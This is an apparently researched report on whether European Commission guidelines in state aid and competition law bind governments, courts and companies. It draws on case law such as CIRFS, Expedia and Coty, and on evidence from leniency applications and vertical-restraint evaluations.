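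Pandemic aid is a partial test. Lexxion's *Draft Regional Aid Guidelines* (2020) reports that the Commission had approved 235 measures by 31 July 2020. Of these, 198 relied on the Treaty provision for serious economic disturbances, which was also the basis of the Commission's special guidelines for the pandemic. Another 24 relied on the provision for damage caused by disasters and exceptional events. Governments could therefore win approval by more than one route. However, their use of a different Treaty provision does not show that they could win approval for aid that failed the criteria in applicable guidelines.

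### How much aid depends on guidelines

Most aid measures never reach this stage because they fall under the Commission's block exemption regulations, which cover standard kinds of aid. In 2023 governments introduced 2,825 new measures under these regulations, or 88 percent of all new measures, according to Commission figures reproduced by Regfollower. But the exempted measures accounted for only about 38 percent of spending, so the roughly 385 others include much of the most expensive aid.

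Guidelines governed at most the other 62 percent of spending, since that share also includes aid that the Commission approved directly under the Treaty. Governments spent 168.23 billion euros on state aid in 2024, down from 203.35 billion in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Member States spent €168.23 billion on State aid in 2024*. Excluding crisis aid, the 2024 total was 152 billion euros, of which Lexxion's *The 2025 Edition of the State Aid Scoreboard* (2026) attributes 60.1 billion to the main block exemption regulation.

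Governments can spend far less than the budgets the Commission approves. According to the Commission's figures for 2023, governments spent 34 percent of the approved budgets for pandemic aid and 19 percent of those for aid under the Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework, the Commission's guidelines for the economic effects of the war in Ukraine. A large approved total therefore shows that governments wrote plans to fit the guidelines, but not that companies received the money.

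Refusals would be an even less reliable measure. A government that expects a refusal can change or drop its plan before the Commission decides, so a low number of refusals could mean that the guidelines have a strong effect or that they demand very little. Spending figures do not show which is true, because the European Commission's *State aid Scoreboard* relies on governments' reports of what they spent, which leave out abandoned plans.

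### When agreement makes guidelines binding

Some guidelines bind governments because the governments have accepted them. Article 108(1) of the Treaty requires the Commission to review existing aid schemes in cooperation with member states and to propose "appropriate measures" where a scheme needs to change. The Commission can use such a proposal to ask governments to bring their existing schemes into line with new guidelines. A government that accepts the proposal must make the changes. If a government refuses, the Commission can open a formal investigation of the scheme.

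The leading case arose from overcapacity in the synthetic fibre industry. In 1977 the Commission wrote to member states asking them not to grant aid that would increase capacity and to notify it of any aid they planned for the industry. The governments agreed, and the Commission renewed the rules every two years. In 1989 the American company Allied Signal asked Spain, Austria and France for aid to build a new polyester plant. CIRFS, the manufacturers' association, warned all three governments that aid would break the rules. Spain and Austria granted nothing, but France awarded a grant for a plant in the Longwy region that would supply tyre makers.

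The Commission sided with France, saying that France had not needed to notify the grant because the rules then covered only textile fibres. It also argued that it had implicitly narrowed the rules in 1988 by approving aid for a German fibre producer, and that equal treatment required the same approach for France. In *Comité International de la Rayonne et des Fibres Synthétiques v Commission* (1993), the Court of Justice rejected these arguments and annulled the Commission's decision. It held that the rules had always covered industrial fibres and were binding because the member states had accepted them. A decision in one case could not amend general rules, and equal treatment did not justify repeating a mistake. The member states' agreement therefore made it harder for the Commission, as well as France, to avoid the rules.

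A Dutch shipbuilder, IJssel-Vliet, later failed to get a grant because of the same principle. In November 1988 it applied for aid to build a 6,500-ton fishing vessel. Under an EU directive, aid for shipbuilding "may be considered compatible" with the common market if it stayed below a ceiling. But the Commission had decided in its fisheries guidelines not to approve such aid for vessels joining the Community fleet, which already had too much capacity. The Dutch government had confirmed in writing that its fisheries aid followed the guidelines, and the minister refused the grant.

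IJssel-Vliet relied on the directive, but the Court of Justice held in *IJssel-Vliet Combinatie BV v Minister van Economische Zaken* (1996) that aid which "may" be compatible is not automatically compatible. The Netherlands had to apply the guidelines because it had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and had accepted them. The acceptance was not entirely voluntary, because the Commission had approved changes to the Dutch shipbuilding scheme on condition that aid for fishing vessels followed the guidelines. The government accepted that condition by putting the changes into effect. The company built the ship anyway, which suggests that it did not need the grant.

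### How recipients fit the criteria

Companies seeking aid have to supply much of the information that shows a plan meets the guidelines. They do this, for example, under the "funding gap" method in the guidelines on important projects of common European interest (large projects that serve EU goals). The method sets aid at roughly the amount the project needs to become viable. If a project would cost 500 million euros and bring in 380 million in today's money over its lifetime, the gap is 120 million. Lexxion's *Applying the Funding Gap Method to an Important Project* describes a 2024 judgment on the method's use for the Fehmarn Belt link between Denmark and Germany.

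An applicant therefore needs a detailed forecast of costs and revenues, and a credible account of what it would do without the aid. It also has a reason to forecast low revenues, since a larger funding gap justifies a larger grant. So the Commission has to check the forecast, and competitors may challenge it in court, as the ferry operator Scandlines did in the Fehmarn Belt case.

Governments also sort projects before they notify the Commission of any aid. The European Commission (2023) published a template for energy infrastructure that helps them work out whether an investment involves no state aid, aid that a regulation exempts, or aid that they must notify. A planner who learns early that one version of a project would need approval can choose another that would not. The template makes this easy, but it does not show how often planners do it.

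Sometimes the government promises changes on the recipient's behalf. In *Braesch* (2023), a case about investors' losses in the rescue of the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, the Court of Justice considered commitments that Italy had made to win approval. According to the law firm De Bandt, individuals cannot challenge such voluntary commitments before the EU courts when a government makes them in the first stage of the Commission's review. The people who bear the cost of these changes may therefore be unable to contest the Commission's approval.

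### Should companies be able to challenge the guidelines?

Gierow (2025) argues in *Beyond administrative guidance* that courts should not look at state aid guidelines in isolation. The EU courts have reasoned that guidelines bind only the Commission, since no government has to grant aid. Gierow objects that such guidelines are often closely tied to the EU's policy objectives, using energy aid and the Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework as examples, and that this raises questions about the Commission's role in state aid control. Gierow concludes that judicial review is needed.

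In the emissions trading case, EU legislation encouraged governments to compensate exposed industries, and the Commission then used guidelines to list the industries it considered exposed. The Commission also uses guidelines to pursue its own industrial policy. In June 2025 it replaced the Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework with one for its Clean Industrial Deal, according to the European Commission's *Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework*. In a text for the new framework, it justified simpler conditions as a way to speed up specific investments. A government can decline to use the framework, but it then gives up an easier route to approval.

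Van Calster (2023) criticises the emissions trading case more directly, arguing that the guidelines were so detailed, and excluded unlisted sectors so clearly, that governments had no real discretion left. The Court's alternative was for a company to wait until the Commission refused aid for it, challenge that refusal, and argue in the same case that the guidelines were unlawful. But this depends on a government notifying the aid, and a fertiliser maker cannot force a government to offer it a subsidy. Under many other EU rules, a company can at least break the rule and contest its validity when the authorities act against it.

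Pikamäe gave practical reasons against allowing direct challenges. The Commission can adopt guidelines quickly, as it did during the banking crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. If any affected competitor could sue, the Commission might become reluctant to publish its criteria, and governments would know less about what it would approve. Pikamäe also suggested that companies could rely on the Commission to revise faulty guidelines. LexisNexis' *EU State aid* reports that the Commission had amended the emissions trading guidelines by early January 2026. But the Commission can choose when to revise guidelines and whom to include. Van Calster replies that the right to go to court should come before concerns about managing caseloads, and that very few companies had lost eligibility in this case.

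A further objection is that the guidelines may not be the real obstacle to aid, because even if a court annulled the list of sectors, a fertiliser maker would still need a willing government and the Commission's approval. The Court of Justice also held that EU state aid law protects companies from distorted competition. It does not give them a right to aid, and if no government compensates fertiliser makers, none of them is at a disadvantage against the others. This is a good answer to a company seeking aid, but it does not settle whether the Commission drew up the list lawfully.

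The Slovenian creditors got an answer on whether the Banking Communication was lawful because Slovenia had passed a law that they could challenge in a national court. The Court of Justice considered the communication's validity over the objections of the Commission and the Slovenian government. The fertiliser makers had no such law to challenge. Guidelines are therefore hardest to challenge when they discourage governments from proposing a measure, which is also when their practical effect is greatest.

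Better access to court might still change few outcomes, because the Commission has wide discretion over the criteria it uses to assess aid. In *Kotnik*, the Court examined the disputed parts of the Banking Communication and found nothing to invalidate them. According to Lexxion's *I) State Aid Guidelines & II) Repayment of State Aid*, no member state has successfully challenged the Commission's state aid guidelines. The EU courts do overturn individual decisions, however. Philip Lee's *EU Energy Case Law Update* (2025) describes a ruling that set aside a 2017 approval and required the Commission to consider public procurement law in its assessment.

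## Do national courts follow Commission guidelines?

National courts are a useful test of whether Commission guidelines have any influence of their own. A national judge has less reason to please the Commission than a finance minister who needs its approval for state aid, because the Commission cannot fine the judge or delay the judgment. Courts that follow the guidelines may therefore do so because they find them convincing.

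The Commission was counting on such influence when it gave up its monopoly on exempting agreements in 2004. In the 1999 white paper proposing the change, it conceded that guidelines might not bind national authorities. It still expected them to make "a valuable contribution to the consistent application of Community law", because it would follow them in its own decisions and hoped the Court of Justice would uphold those decisions. Georgieva (2017), in *Competition soft law in French and German courts*, tested whether guidelines had made national judgments more consistent.

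### What EU law requires of judges

The basic rule comes from *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), in which a Brussels labour court hearing an occupational disease claim asked the Court of Justice about two Commission recommendations from the 1960s. The Court held that recommendations cannot create rights that individuals may enforce in a national court. But because recommendations have some legal effect, national courts must take them into consideration when deciding disputes. This duty matters most where a recommendation helps to interpret the national measures that implement it, or supplements binding EU law.

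Taking a text into consideration may mean little more than reading it, but the Court of Justice required more in a Dutch case about termination rates, the charges one phone company pays another for connecting a call to its customer. In 2009 the Commission recommended that regulators base these rates only on the extra cost of carrying such calls, with no contribution to fixed costs. The Dutch regulator set a rate of 1.2 cents a minute in 2010. A Dutch appeal tribunal said the recommendation was not binding, allowed a share of fixed costs and doubled the rate to 2.4 cents. When the regulator later set a rate of 1.019 cents, the tribunal imposed a temporary rate of 1.861 cents and asked the Court how far it could depart from the recommendation.

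The Court ruled in 2016 that a national court may depart from this recommendation only if the facts of the case, in particular the characteristics of the national market, require it. Kovács, Tóth and Forgács (2016), in *Effects of European Soft Law at National Administrative Courts*, read the case as showing how close a recommendation can come to binding law. However, EU telecoms law required regulators to take "the utmost account" of the Commission's recommendations, and competition law does not require this for guidelines. Regulation 1/2003 forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement but has no such rule for guidelines.

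The Court has therefore required less of national judges in competition cases. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), a company seeking compensation from members of a cartel asked the German competition authority for the documents the members had handed over in return for leniency. The Court held that the Commission's notices on leniency and on cooperation between authorities did not bind the member states, and left the German court to weigh the interests for and against disclosure. In *Post Danmark II* (2015), the Court held that the Commission's practice under its guidance on abuse of dominance did not bind national authorities or courts.

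### Expedia and the 10 percent threshold

The fullest ruling on the question arose from a joint venture between the French state railway, SNCF, and the American travel company Expedia. In 2001 they set up a subsidiary that operated as an online travel agency on SNCF's ticket website, so anyone who came to buy a train ticket also saw the subsidiary's hotels and holidays. Rival travel agencies complained to the French competition authority.

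EU law prohibits an agreement only if it restricts competition appreciably. In a 2001 notice, the Commission considered an agreement between competitors too minor to matter if their combined share of each affected market was 10 percent or less. For companies that did not compete with each other, the limit was 15 percent each. The Commission promised not to open proceedings against agreements within these limits unless they contained serious restrictions such as price fixing. France copied the thresholds into its commercial code, but the code permitted the French authority to drop such cases and did not require it to.

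The French authority found that Expedia and SNCF together held more than 10 percent of the market for online leisure travel services, which put them above the threshold, so the notice did not cover them. In February 2009 it fined SNCF 5 million euros and Expedia 500,000 euros. Expedia appealed, arguing that the authority had overestimated the market share. Without directly answering that argument, the Paris Court of Appeal held that the authority could have acted even if the companies had been below the threshold.

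Under Regulation 1/2003, a national authority may not use national law to prohibit an agreement that does not restrict competition under EU law. If the notice's thresholds defined what EU law allowed, France could not punish an agreement that fell below them. The Cour de cassation (2011), France's highest court for such cases, was unsure whether the thresholds created a presumption that nobody could rebut. It also doubted whether the Commission would leave alone a small agreement whose object was to restrict competition. It referred the question of the notice's legal status to the Court of Justice.

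In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that a national authority may apply the Treaty's ban to an agreement below the thresholds in the Commission's de minimis notice if the agreement appreciably restricts competition. *EU Court Narrows Scope of the De Minimis Principle* (Little, 2013) sets out the Court's reasons. The notice described itself as guidance for national authorities and courts, and the Commission had published it in the series of the Official Journal that does not contain binding acts. National authorities had also not signed a declaration that they would comply with it, although they had done so for some other notices. According to Soulier Avocats' *Agreements of minor importance can be investigated and prohibited in France*, an authority may take the thresholds into account but does not have to.

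The Court then went further than the French judges had asked. Some agreements are unlawful "by object", meaning they are so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove any actual effect on the market. The Court held that any such agreement restricts competition appreciably if it may affect trade between member states. As Little points out, two competitors with a combined share of 3 percent can now break the law without affecting competition. The Cour de cassation applied the ruling on 16 April 2013, according to Mondaq's *French Supreme Court confirms the ability of NCAs to take action* (2013). The Commission rewrote its notice in 2014 to take account of the judgment.

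A company below the threshold could thus hold the Commission to the notice, because of the self-binding effect, but not the French authority. Advocate General Kokott had proposed in her opinion on the case that national authorities and courts should remain free to disagree with the Commission, but should have to consider its assessment and give reasons for departing from it. The Court did not adopt this proposal. Kovács and colleagues think the Court should have paid more attention to general principles of law, because EU competition law could otherwise mean different things in different countries.

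### How courts have used the guidelines

Georgieva searched case-law databases for French and German judgments from May 2004 to November 2015 that mentioned the Commission's main competition guidelines, and found 44 from France and 40 from Germany. These are a small part of all competition litigation. If Germany continued to have about 200 cases a year, the rate earlier research found for 2000 to 2010, the 40 German judgments would be less than 2 percent of the country's total.

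Georgieva sorted judgments by how the court had treated the guideline. Endorsement means that the court openly relied on it, and rejection means that the court refused to apply it. Neglect means that a party invoked the guideline and the court ignored the point. Persuasion means that the court never discussed the guideline but reasoned in the same way. In the French and German study, endorsement is part of a broader category called recognition. Recognition was by far the most common response in both countries, but by definition it also includes courts that engage with a guideline and disagree with it.

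Georgieva (2016), in *The judicial reception of competition soft law*, found more varied results in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In a data set of 103 cases covering all four countries, 62 percent of references to the Commission's competition guidelines were to the Guidelines on Vertical Restraints, 16 percent to the guidelines on exempting beneficial agreements, 13 percent to those on cooperation between competitors, and 8 percent to the guidance on abuse of dominance. Courts rejected or ignored the guidance on dominance more often than not, and the great majority of endorsements concerned the vertical guidelines.

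Vertical restraints are restrictions in agreements between companies at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its retailers. A binding EU regulation, the vertical block exemption, permits most of these agreements if neither side has more than 30 percent of its market. The exemption does not cover agreements with certain "hardcore" restrictions, such as a fixed resale price. The guidelines explain the regulation and discuss how to assess agreements that fall outside it. The judgments in the French and German study concern the 2000 and 2010 versions, which the Commission replaced in 2022.

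Many of the endorsements concern these guidelines, partly because national courts hear many disputes over vertical agreements. The French and German authorities have traditionally pursued such agreements, and German companies often sue each other over them. Cartels are harder to prove, so they lead to fewer cases. The guidelines are also fairly precise, and a judge can use them while applying a binding regulation. In one German case, an association that negotiated with publishers on behalf of press wholesalers claimed that the block exemption covered its exclusive sales territories. The exemption required that wholesalers remain free to make "passive" sales, in which a customer from another territory approaches the wholesaler. The Düsseldorf court used the guidelines to decide what counted as a passive sale.

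In other cases, judges cited a guideline as shorthand for existing law. The same Düsseldorf court reviewed an order against the hotel booking site HRS, which had barred hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. The court used a paragraph of the exemption guidelines to assess whether HRS had shown that this restriction brought benefits, but that paragraph restated a test from earlier Commission decisions. The court would probably have applied the same test without the guidelines.

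Judges were more cautious when a guideline might have decided the case. Several French banks, including Crédit Lyonnais, challenged a decision that their joint system for processing cheques was a cartel. The Paris Court of Appeal cited one guideline that summarised the case law, but ignored a passage the banks had invoked from another, under which companies do not restrict competition by joining forces to do something none of them could do alone. The court cleared the banks on the basis of French banking regulation instead. In a dispute over the rights to show horse races in betting shops, an English appeal judge saw "a good deal of force" in the same passage but preferred to decide the case on another basis. Georgieva suggests that judges avoid such passages because the rule that decides a case has to come from binding law.

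### Bans on sales through online marketplaces

The better test is a guideline on which the courts had not yet ruled. Like many makers of branded goods, the French cosmetics company Pierre Fabre supplied only retailers that met its quality standards, and it banned them from selling online. In 2008 the French competition authority held that the ban was unlawful by object, relying heavily on the Commission's 2000 guidelines, which stated that dealers should be free to sell online. When Pierre Fabre argued that the guidelines had no legal value, the authority called them a useful "analytical guide".

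The Paris Court of Appeal was less sure, noting that neither the guidelines nor the Commission's written observations in the case were binding, and it asked the Court of Justice to interpret the law. In 2011 the Court of Justice agreed with the French authority that a ban of this kind was unlawful by object unless the company could justify it, but did not discuss what weight the guidelines should have. In a similar case in 2014, the French authority argued that a company should have known from the guidelines that its conduct was illegal. The Paris court disagreed and reduced the fine because the law had been uncertain.

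By then a narrower question had come up: whether a manufacturer could let its retailers sell on their own websites but keep them off marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay. The only EU text on the point was paragraph 54 of the 2010 guidelines, which said that a supplier could set standards for how its distributors use other companies' platforms. For example, it could require that customers not reach a distributor's site through a site carrying the platform's name or logo. In practice this would allow a ban on most marketplaces, but the wording was obscure. Georgieva found that courts disagreed about the paragraph's meaning and relevance.

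| Court and product | View of the marketplace ban | Treatment of paragraph 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Schleswig, on appeal (Casio cameras) | Unlawful by object | Allows quality standards, but not a total ban |
| Frankfurt District Court (Coty perfume, Deuter rucksacks) | Unlawful by object | Conflicts with binding law |
| Frankfurt, on appeal (Deuter rucksacks) | Lawful if it protects quality and does not discriminate | Endorsed the Commission's reasoning |
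| Berlin, on appeal (Scout schoolbags) | Unlawful, because the maker itself supplied discount stores | No objection to the guidelines |
| Paris, on appeal (Caudalie cosmetics) | A blanket ban may be unlawful | Not mentioned |

The two Frankfurt courts disagreed about paragraph 54 in the same rucksack case. The lower court thought the *Pierre Fabre* judgment had overtaken the paragraph. Georgieva considers this a very broad reading, since that judgment concerned a ban on all internet sales and the older version of the guidelines. The appeal court endorsed paragraph 54, which is the clearest sign of agreement with the Commission but does not prove that the paragraph changed the outcome. In 2009, before the paragraph existed, a Munich court had held that marketplace bans did not exclude a distinct group of customers, because marketplace shoppers can also be reached in other ways.

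In the Caudalie case, the Paris Court of Appeal relied on recent decisions by the French and German competition authorities, which contradicted the Commission's position. The 1999 white paper had predicted that the Commission would set out an approach and national authorities would then adopt it, but here the national authorities had developed their own.

The Court of Justice settled most of the dispute in December 2017, after the Frankfurt appeal court referred the Coty case to it. It held that a supplier of luxury goods may bar its authorised retailers from selling through platforms that customers can recognise as belonging to someone else, if the ban is proportionate and uniformly applied. That was close to the Commission's position. But for more than seven years after the Commission adopted paragraph 54, a manufacturer that relied on it could win or lose depending on which court heard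 the case.

### Hungary's deference to its competition authority

Hungarian courts have followed EU soft law much more readily. Kovács and colleagues conclude that administrative courts treat it as practically binding. They base this on selected cases and their professional experience (Kovács is a judge at Hungary's highest court), and did not count judgments. In a companion article, *The Legal Effects of European Soft Law* (2016), the three write that a company could not successfully argue in a national court that it need not read soft law because it is not law.

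Much of the effect comes from the Hungarian competition authority, which has followed the Commission's texts since before Hungary joined the EU. The Commission uses thresholds of 5 percent market share and 40 million euros in turnover to judge whether an agreement affects trade between member states, and the Hungarian authority has applied these thresholds as if they were law. In a decision against MasterCard in January 2016, it cited the Commission's guidance on abuse of dominance more than thirty times. Georgieva found only one French judgment that mentioned this guidance, and no German judgments that did.

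When a company appeals, the court largely defers to the authority. It overturns a decision that is unlawful, unreasonable or illogical, but not one that merely follows a debatable guideline. Kovács and colleagues explain that judges often lack the technical expertise to question the authority's judgment and are reluctant to make policy choices. Once the authority has used a guideline, it is therefore hard to challenge successfully, even though the authority was free to ignore it. No party had yet challenged the legality of the Commission's competition guidelines before a Hungarian court, perhaps because companies expected to gain little by doing so.

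The difference from Germany may be due more to who makes the first decision than to national attitudes. Many of the German marketplace cases were disputes between private companies, so the court had no authority's decision to defer to and had to interpret the law itself. Hungarian civil courts rarely apply EU competition rules, so there is no equivalent set of cases to compare. Courts do not always defer when an authority has decided first, since the Paris court in France questioned the guidelines even when the authority had relied on them.

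### Cases that the counts leave out

Georgieva found only two cases of persuasion, both in French courts. In each, a party had invoked the vertical guidelines, and the court reached a result compatible with them but quoted only the regulation. Georgieva's search would have missed these judgments if no party had mentioned the guidelines. Even a complete search could not show whether a judge had read the guidelines or reached the same view independently.

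National courts may neglect Commission guidelines less than it appears. A court has no reason to discuss a guideline if it decides the case under national law, or if the party citing the guideline has not proved the facts. French judgments in private disputes are also hard to find. One report listed only 58 for 2004 to 2012 and acknowledged that much of the information was not easily accessible.

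A larger gap is that the case law leaves out disputes that never reach a judge. If a guideline is clear and both sides expect a court to accept it, they have little to argue about, and the company may already have written its contracts to fit the guideline. Courts therefore see disproportionately many disputes over guidelines that are new, vague or doubtful. The marketplace cases are good evidence of how courts treat an obscure paragraph, but they probably make guidelines in general look weaker than they are. The many endorsements have the opposite bias, because courts endorsed guidelines most readily when the guidelines repeated or explained existing law.

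### Should judges defer to the Commission?

In *Soft Law in EU Competition Law and its Judicial Reception*, Georgieva argues that courts are responsible for legal certainty and should not ignore texts that the Commission wrote to keep the law consistent. A manufacturer that sells in ten countries can safely use one contract in all of them only if their courts interpret the rules the same way.

The main objection to courts treating the guidelines as law is that the Commission also investigates and fines companies under the rules it interprets, so its interpretation would have an advantage over theirs. Treating guidelines as law also lets the Commission make rules without the Parliament or the Council. Hungary's Constitutional Court took a strict view of the same problem in national law, holding that official guidelines and circulars, including a police circular on wheel clamps, violated the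 constitution if the law on legislation did not provide for them. Kovács and colleagues consider this approach counterproductive, because people have less legal certainty if authorities do not say how they decide cases.

The dispute over marketplaces weakens the argument that courts should follow guidelines for the sake of consistency. The German courts disagreed about what paragraph 54 meant, so a duty to follow it would not have made their rulings consistent. Deference makes judgments consistent only when the text is clear, and courts don't need to defer to a clear text that repeats existing case law. The argument is strongest for details that the law leaves open and that could reasonably be settled in almost any way, such as the exact market share below which an agreement is too small to matter. *Expedia* concerned such a detail, but the Court left national authorities free to choose their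 own answer.

Kokott's proposal to make judges explain any departure from the guidelines seems the best compromise. Judges could still disagree with the guidelines, but they could not simply ignore an inconvenient paragraph, and an appeal court could review their reasons. The Court of Justice would have to resolve the remaining disagreements, but few national competition cases reach it. Kovács and colleagues want it to be easier for national judges to ask the Court about soft law, including whether they may depart from it. Georgieva wants the Court to explain the legal effect of guidelines when it receives such cases, as it could have done in *Pierre Fabre*.

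## Do companies change their behaviour because of competition guidelines?

Companies that write their contracts to fit the Commission's guidelines rarely appear in court judgments, so evidence about them comes mainly from surveys, application numbers and lawyers' accounts. These sources seldom establish that the guidelines caused a company's behaviour. The guidelines' influence also depends heavily on what a company gains by following them, which may be protection from the ban on restrictive agreements, a lower fine, or only a clearer idea of what the law means.

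### Contracts that fit the safe harbour

Under the vertical block exemption, the law presumes that an agreement is legal if it meets the regulation's conditions on market share and hardcore restrictions. Outside this safe harbour, a company must judge for itself whether the agreement's benefits outweigh the harm to competition, usually with help from lawyers and sometimes economists. Under the 1999 version of the regulation, the Commission never used its power to withdraw the exemption, so companies had good reason to rely on that protection.

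The guidelines matter when the regulation leaves open what a company can put in its contracts. Suppose a maker of running shoes worries that customers will try on its shoes in a shop and then order them from a cheaper website. The regulation lets the company limit supply to retailers that meet its standards. In the 2010 guidelines, the Commission clarified that those standards could include having a physical shop, which excludes retailers that sell only online. The company's lawyers can write that condition into the contract.

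Before replacing the 2010 rules in 2022, the Commission asked companies and their advisers how well the rules worked. Its *Evaluation of the Vertical Block Exemption Regulation* (2020) reports 164 replies to an online questionnaire. Of these, 143 (87 percent) credited the regulation and guidelines with helping markets perform well, though some saw only a partial effect. If both texts were gone, 135 expected only negative effects. Ninety-nine expected compliance costs to rise if the regulation lapsed, one of them at least tenfold. The Commission has since evaluated its separate exemption for the motor vehicle sector and, according to VBB (2026), similarly found that the rules are still relevant but need updating.

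These answers show that companies value the rules, but they don't show which clauses the companies would have written without them. Respondents chose to take part, and many were business associations, which often did not know what their members spent on compliance. The Commission received few cost figures, and these ranged from 50–100 euros a year at one small company to 20 percent of turnover at a large one. Taranic, Hausemer and colleagues (2020), in *Support Studies for the Evaluation of the VBER*, tried to fill the gap with ten case studies. They interviewed law firms, industry associations, a professor and only one manufacturer, but no interviewee could give a figure.

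Separating the effects of the guidelines from those of the regulation is even harder. The Commission evaluated the two together and found that companies do not distinguish between them when adding up their costs. National authorities expected their own costs to rise without the guidelines, and the case studies pointed to higher legal costs for companies, but these are opinions about a hypothetical. The evaluation contains surveys and interviews but no causal estimate of how the guidelines changed contracts.

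Companies' complaints are better evidence than their praise that the rules affect their contracts, because otherwise they would have little reason to seek changes. Sixty-six respondents thought some of the listed hardcore restrictions could be beneficial, most often restrictions on online sales (43) and on resale prices (41). Another 36 objected that the exemption did not cover non-compete clauses, which stop a distributor from selling rival products, if they lasted more than five years or had no time limit. But these limits are in the regulation, so the complaints mainly show the effect of binding law.

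The growth of online shopping also changed contracts. The share of Europeans buying online doubled in the decade or so after 2008, and comparing prices became much easier. In response, manufacturers opened their own online shops, more often supplied only approved retailers, and added clauses such as bans on retailers selling through online marketplaces. They would probably have wanted more control over their retailers whatever the guidelines said. The guidelines more likely influenced how they got it, since the safe harbour covers a system of approved retailers but not a fixed resale price.

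Yet interviews for the support studies suggest that many suppliers still fix resale prices, according to Freshfields' *A fresh look at vertical restraints*. National authorities reported 391 cases on vertical agreements between June 2010 and January 2020, and slightly more than half involved price restrictions. In 2025 the Commission fined the fashion houses Gucci, Chloé and Loewe for controlling retailers' prices, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. The prospect of a fine has not stopped suppliers from fixing resale prices, though the practice might be even more common without the rules.

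### Lower fines for cartel members that confess

The Leniency Notice offers companies a direct reward for reporting their cartels. Under the current version, from 2006, the first cartel member to come forward pays no fine if its evidence lets the Commission start a targeted investigation or prove the infringement. Later applicants can get reduced fines if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. All applicants must cooperate fully and, in most cases, leave the cartel immediately. A company that coerced others into joining cannot get immunity.

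The effect of the Commission's leniency notice is relatively easy to separate from that of the law behind it, because binding law creates the fine but the promise to waive it comes from the notice. The Commission received more than 20 immunity applications a year on average between 2002 and 2012, according to Linklaters' *The European Commission pleads for leniency, but does it convince potential applicants?*. Of 25 cartel cases under investigation between 2010 and 2017, 23 began with a leniency application. Without the promised leniency, so many companies probably would not have volunteered evidence against themselves.

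Leniency applications then fell sharply. Rivas, in *EU: Leniency*, reports 46 in 2014 and 24 in 2016. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applications fell from 432 in 2015 to 163 in 2020. The 2006 notice remained in force throughout, so something other than the notice must have changed.

Many lawyers blame damages claims. A company with immunity pays no fine, but its customers can still sue for the higher prices they paid. The Damages Directive of 2014 made such claims more likely to follow a Commission decision. It also barred claimants from ever obtaining the statements that companies make when they apply for leniency, and it made a company with immunity liable, in principle, only to its own customers. But by 2023 these protections were only beginning to take effect.

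In a simplified example, a cartel member expects a fine of 60 million euros and damages of 30 million if the cartel is exposed, and puts the chance of exposure at 20 percent.

| What the company counts | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting first |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 20% × €60 million = €12 million | €0 |
| Fine and damages | 20% × €90 million = €18 million | €30 million |

If the company considers only the fine, it should confess. Once it includes damages, silence is cheaper, because confessing makes the claims certain. If the chance of exposure rises above one third, confessing becomes the cheaper choice again, since silence then costs more than 30 million euros. A company that suspects another cartel member is about to confess therefore has good reason to confess quickly.

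The European Union's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) describes how the Commission investigated the decline. It consulted experienced lawyers and other competition agencies, and reviewed surveys and five years of its own decisions. Damages claims were its first explanation, and it found four others:

- Some companies were unsure whether newer practices counted as cartels.
- Members of international cartels had to deal with more leniency programmes, whose rules differed.
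- In some member states, employees could face personal penalties even if their company got leniency.
- Companies may have thought that the Commission was unlikely to discover a cartel by itself.

This is informed opinion, but it cannot show how much each factor contributed. Germany's Monopolies Commission, an expert body on competition policy, has pointed out that the available data do not prove that damages claims caused the fall, according to Osborne Clarke. The decline across the OECD is another reason for caution, because the directive does not apply in the many member countries outside the EU. However, a company that fears claims in Europe may decide not to report an international cartel anywhere. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Cartel Enforcement Policy and Practice* also discusses a more hopeful explanation, that companies' compliance programmes had left fewer cartels to report,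 but presents damages claims as the more likely cause.

Leniency applications to the Commission recovered in 2022, to twice the number in 2021 and three times the number in 2020. In October 2022 the Commission published answers to frequently asked questions about leniency and began letting lawyers describe a client's conduct without naming the client. This guidance came too late to explain most of the increase, which had started in 2021. That year, the Commission fined almost 40 corporate groups a total of nearly 1.7 billion euros and resumed its raids as pandemic travel restrictions eased, which in the example would raise the chance of exposure. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) suggests that companies have also become better at predicting the effect of damages claims. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) mentions a "significant number" of leniency applications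 but does not give the figure.

None of these numbers measures how many cartels the notice prevented. If leniency works, applications should first rise as existing cartels confess, then fall as fewer companies form new ones. A decline can therefore indicate success or failure. Econometric studies have to infer the number of hidden cartels from those that authorities discover. Descriptive studies can answer other questions. For example, *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* examines how the Commission detected cartels, how long its investigations took and whether repeat offending was common. *The Decline and Fall of the Leniency Programme in Europe* (2018) also relies on Commission statistics, because there was too little data from national authorities.

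The number of applications may also overstate how many cartels the notice exposes. According to Mondaq, many companies probably now apply after the Commission has already begun investigating. In those cases, the notice changes how a company under suspicion behaves and helps the Commission prove its case, but it does not uncover the cartel.

The effect of the Fining Guidelines is even harder to assess. The threat of a fine comes from the Commission's legal powers, and the Commission could impose the same fines without publishing its method. Publishing the method lets companies estimate their fines, which might deter those that had expected lower fines but reassure those that had expected higher ones. The 2006 guidelines also raised fines for large companies and long-running cartels, so a clear fall in cartels after that year could be due to either the higher fines or the published text.

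### Guidance that offers only clarity

In 2004, companies lost the option of notifying the Commission of their agreements, and the Commission adopted a notice that let them ask for informal guidance on novel questions. A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law* reports that the Commission issued no guidance letters until 2020, when it sent two about health care cooperation during the pandemic. It made guidance easier to request in 2022 and issued two more letters in July 2025. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* calls the 2025 letters the first formal use of the notice, so the total for 21 years is only two or four, depending on whether the 2020 letters count.

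That total counts only answers, so it leaves out requests the Commission declined and companies that never asked because the conditions were too strict. It is therefore poor evidence that companies did not want guidance, but it shows that a company with a new idea could rarely expect a formal answer.

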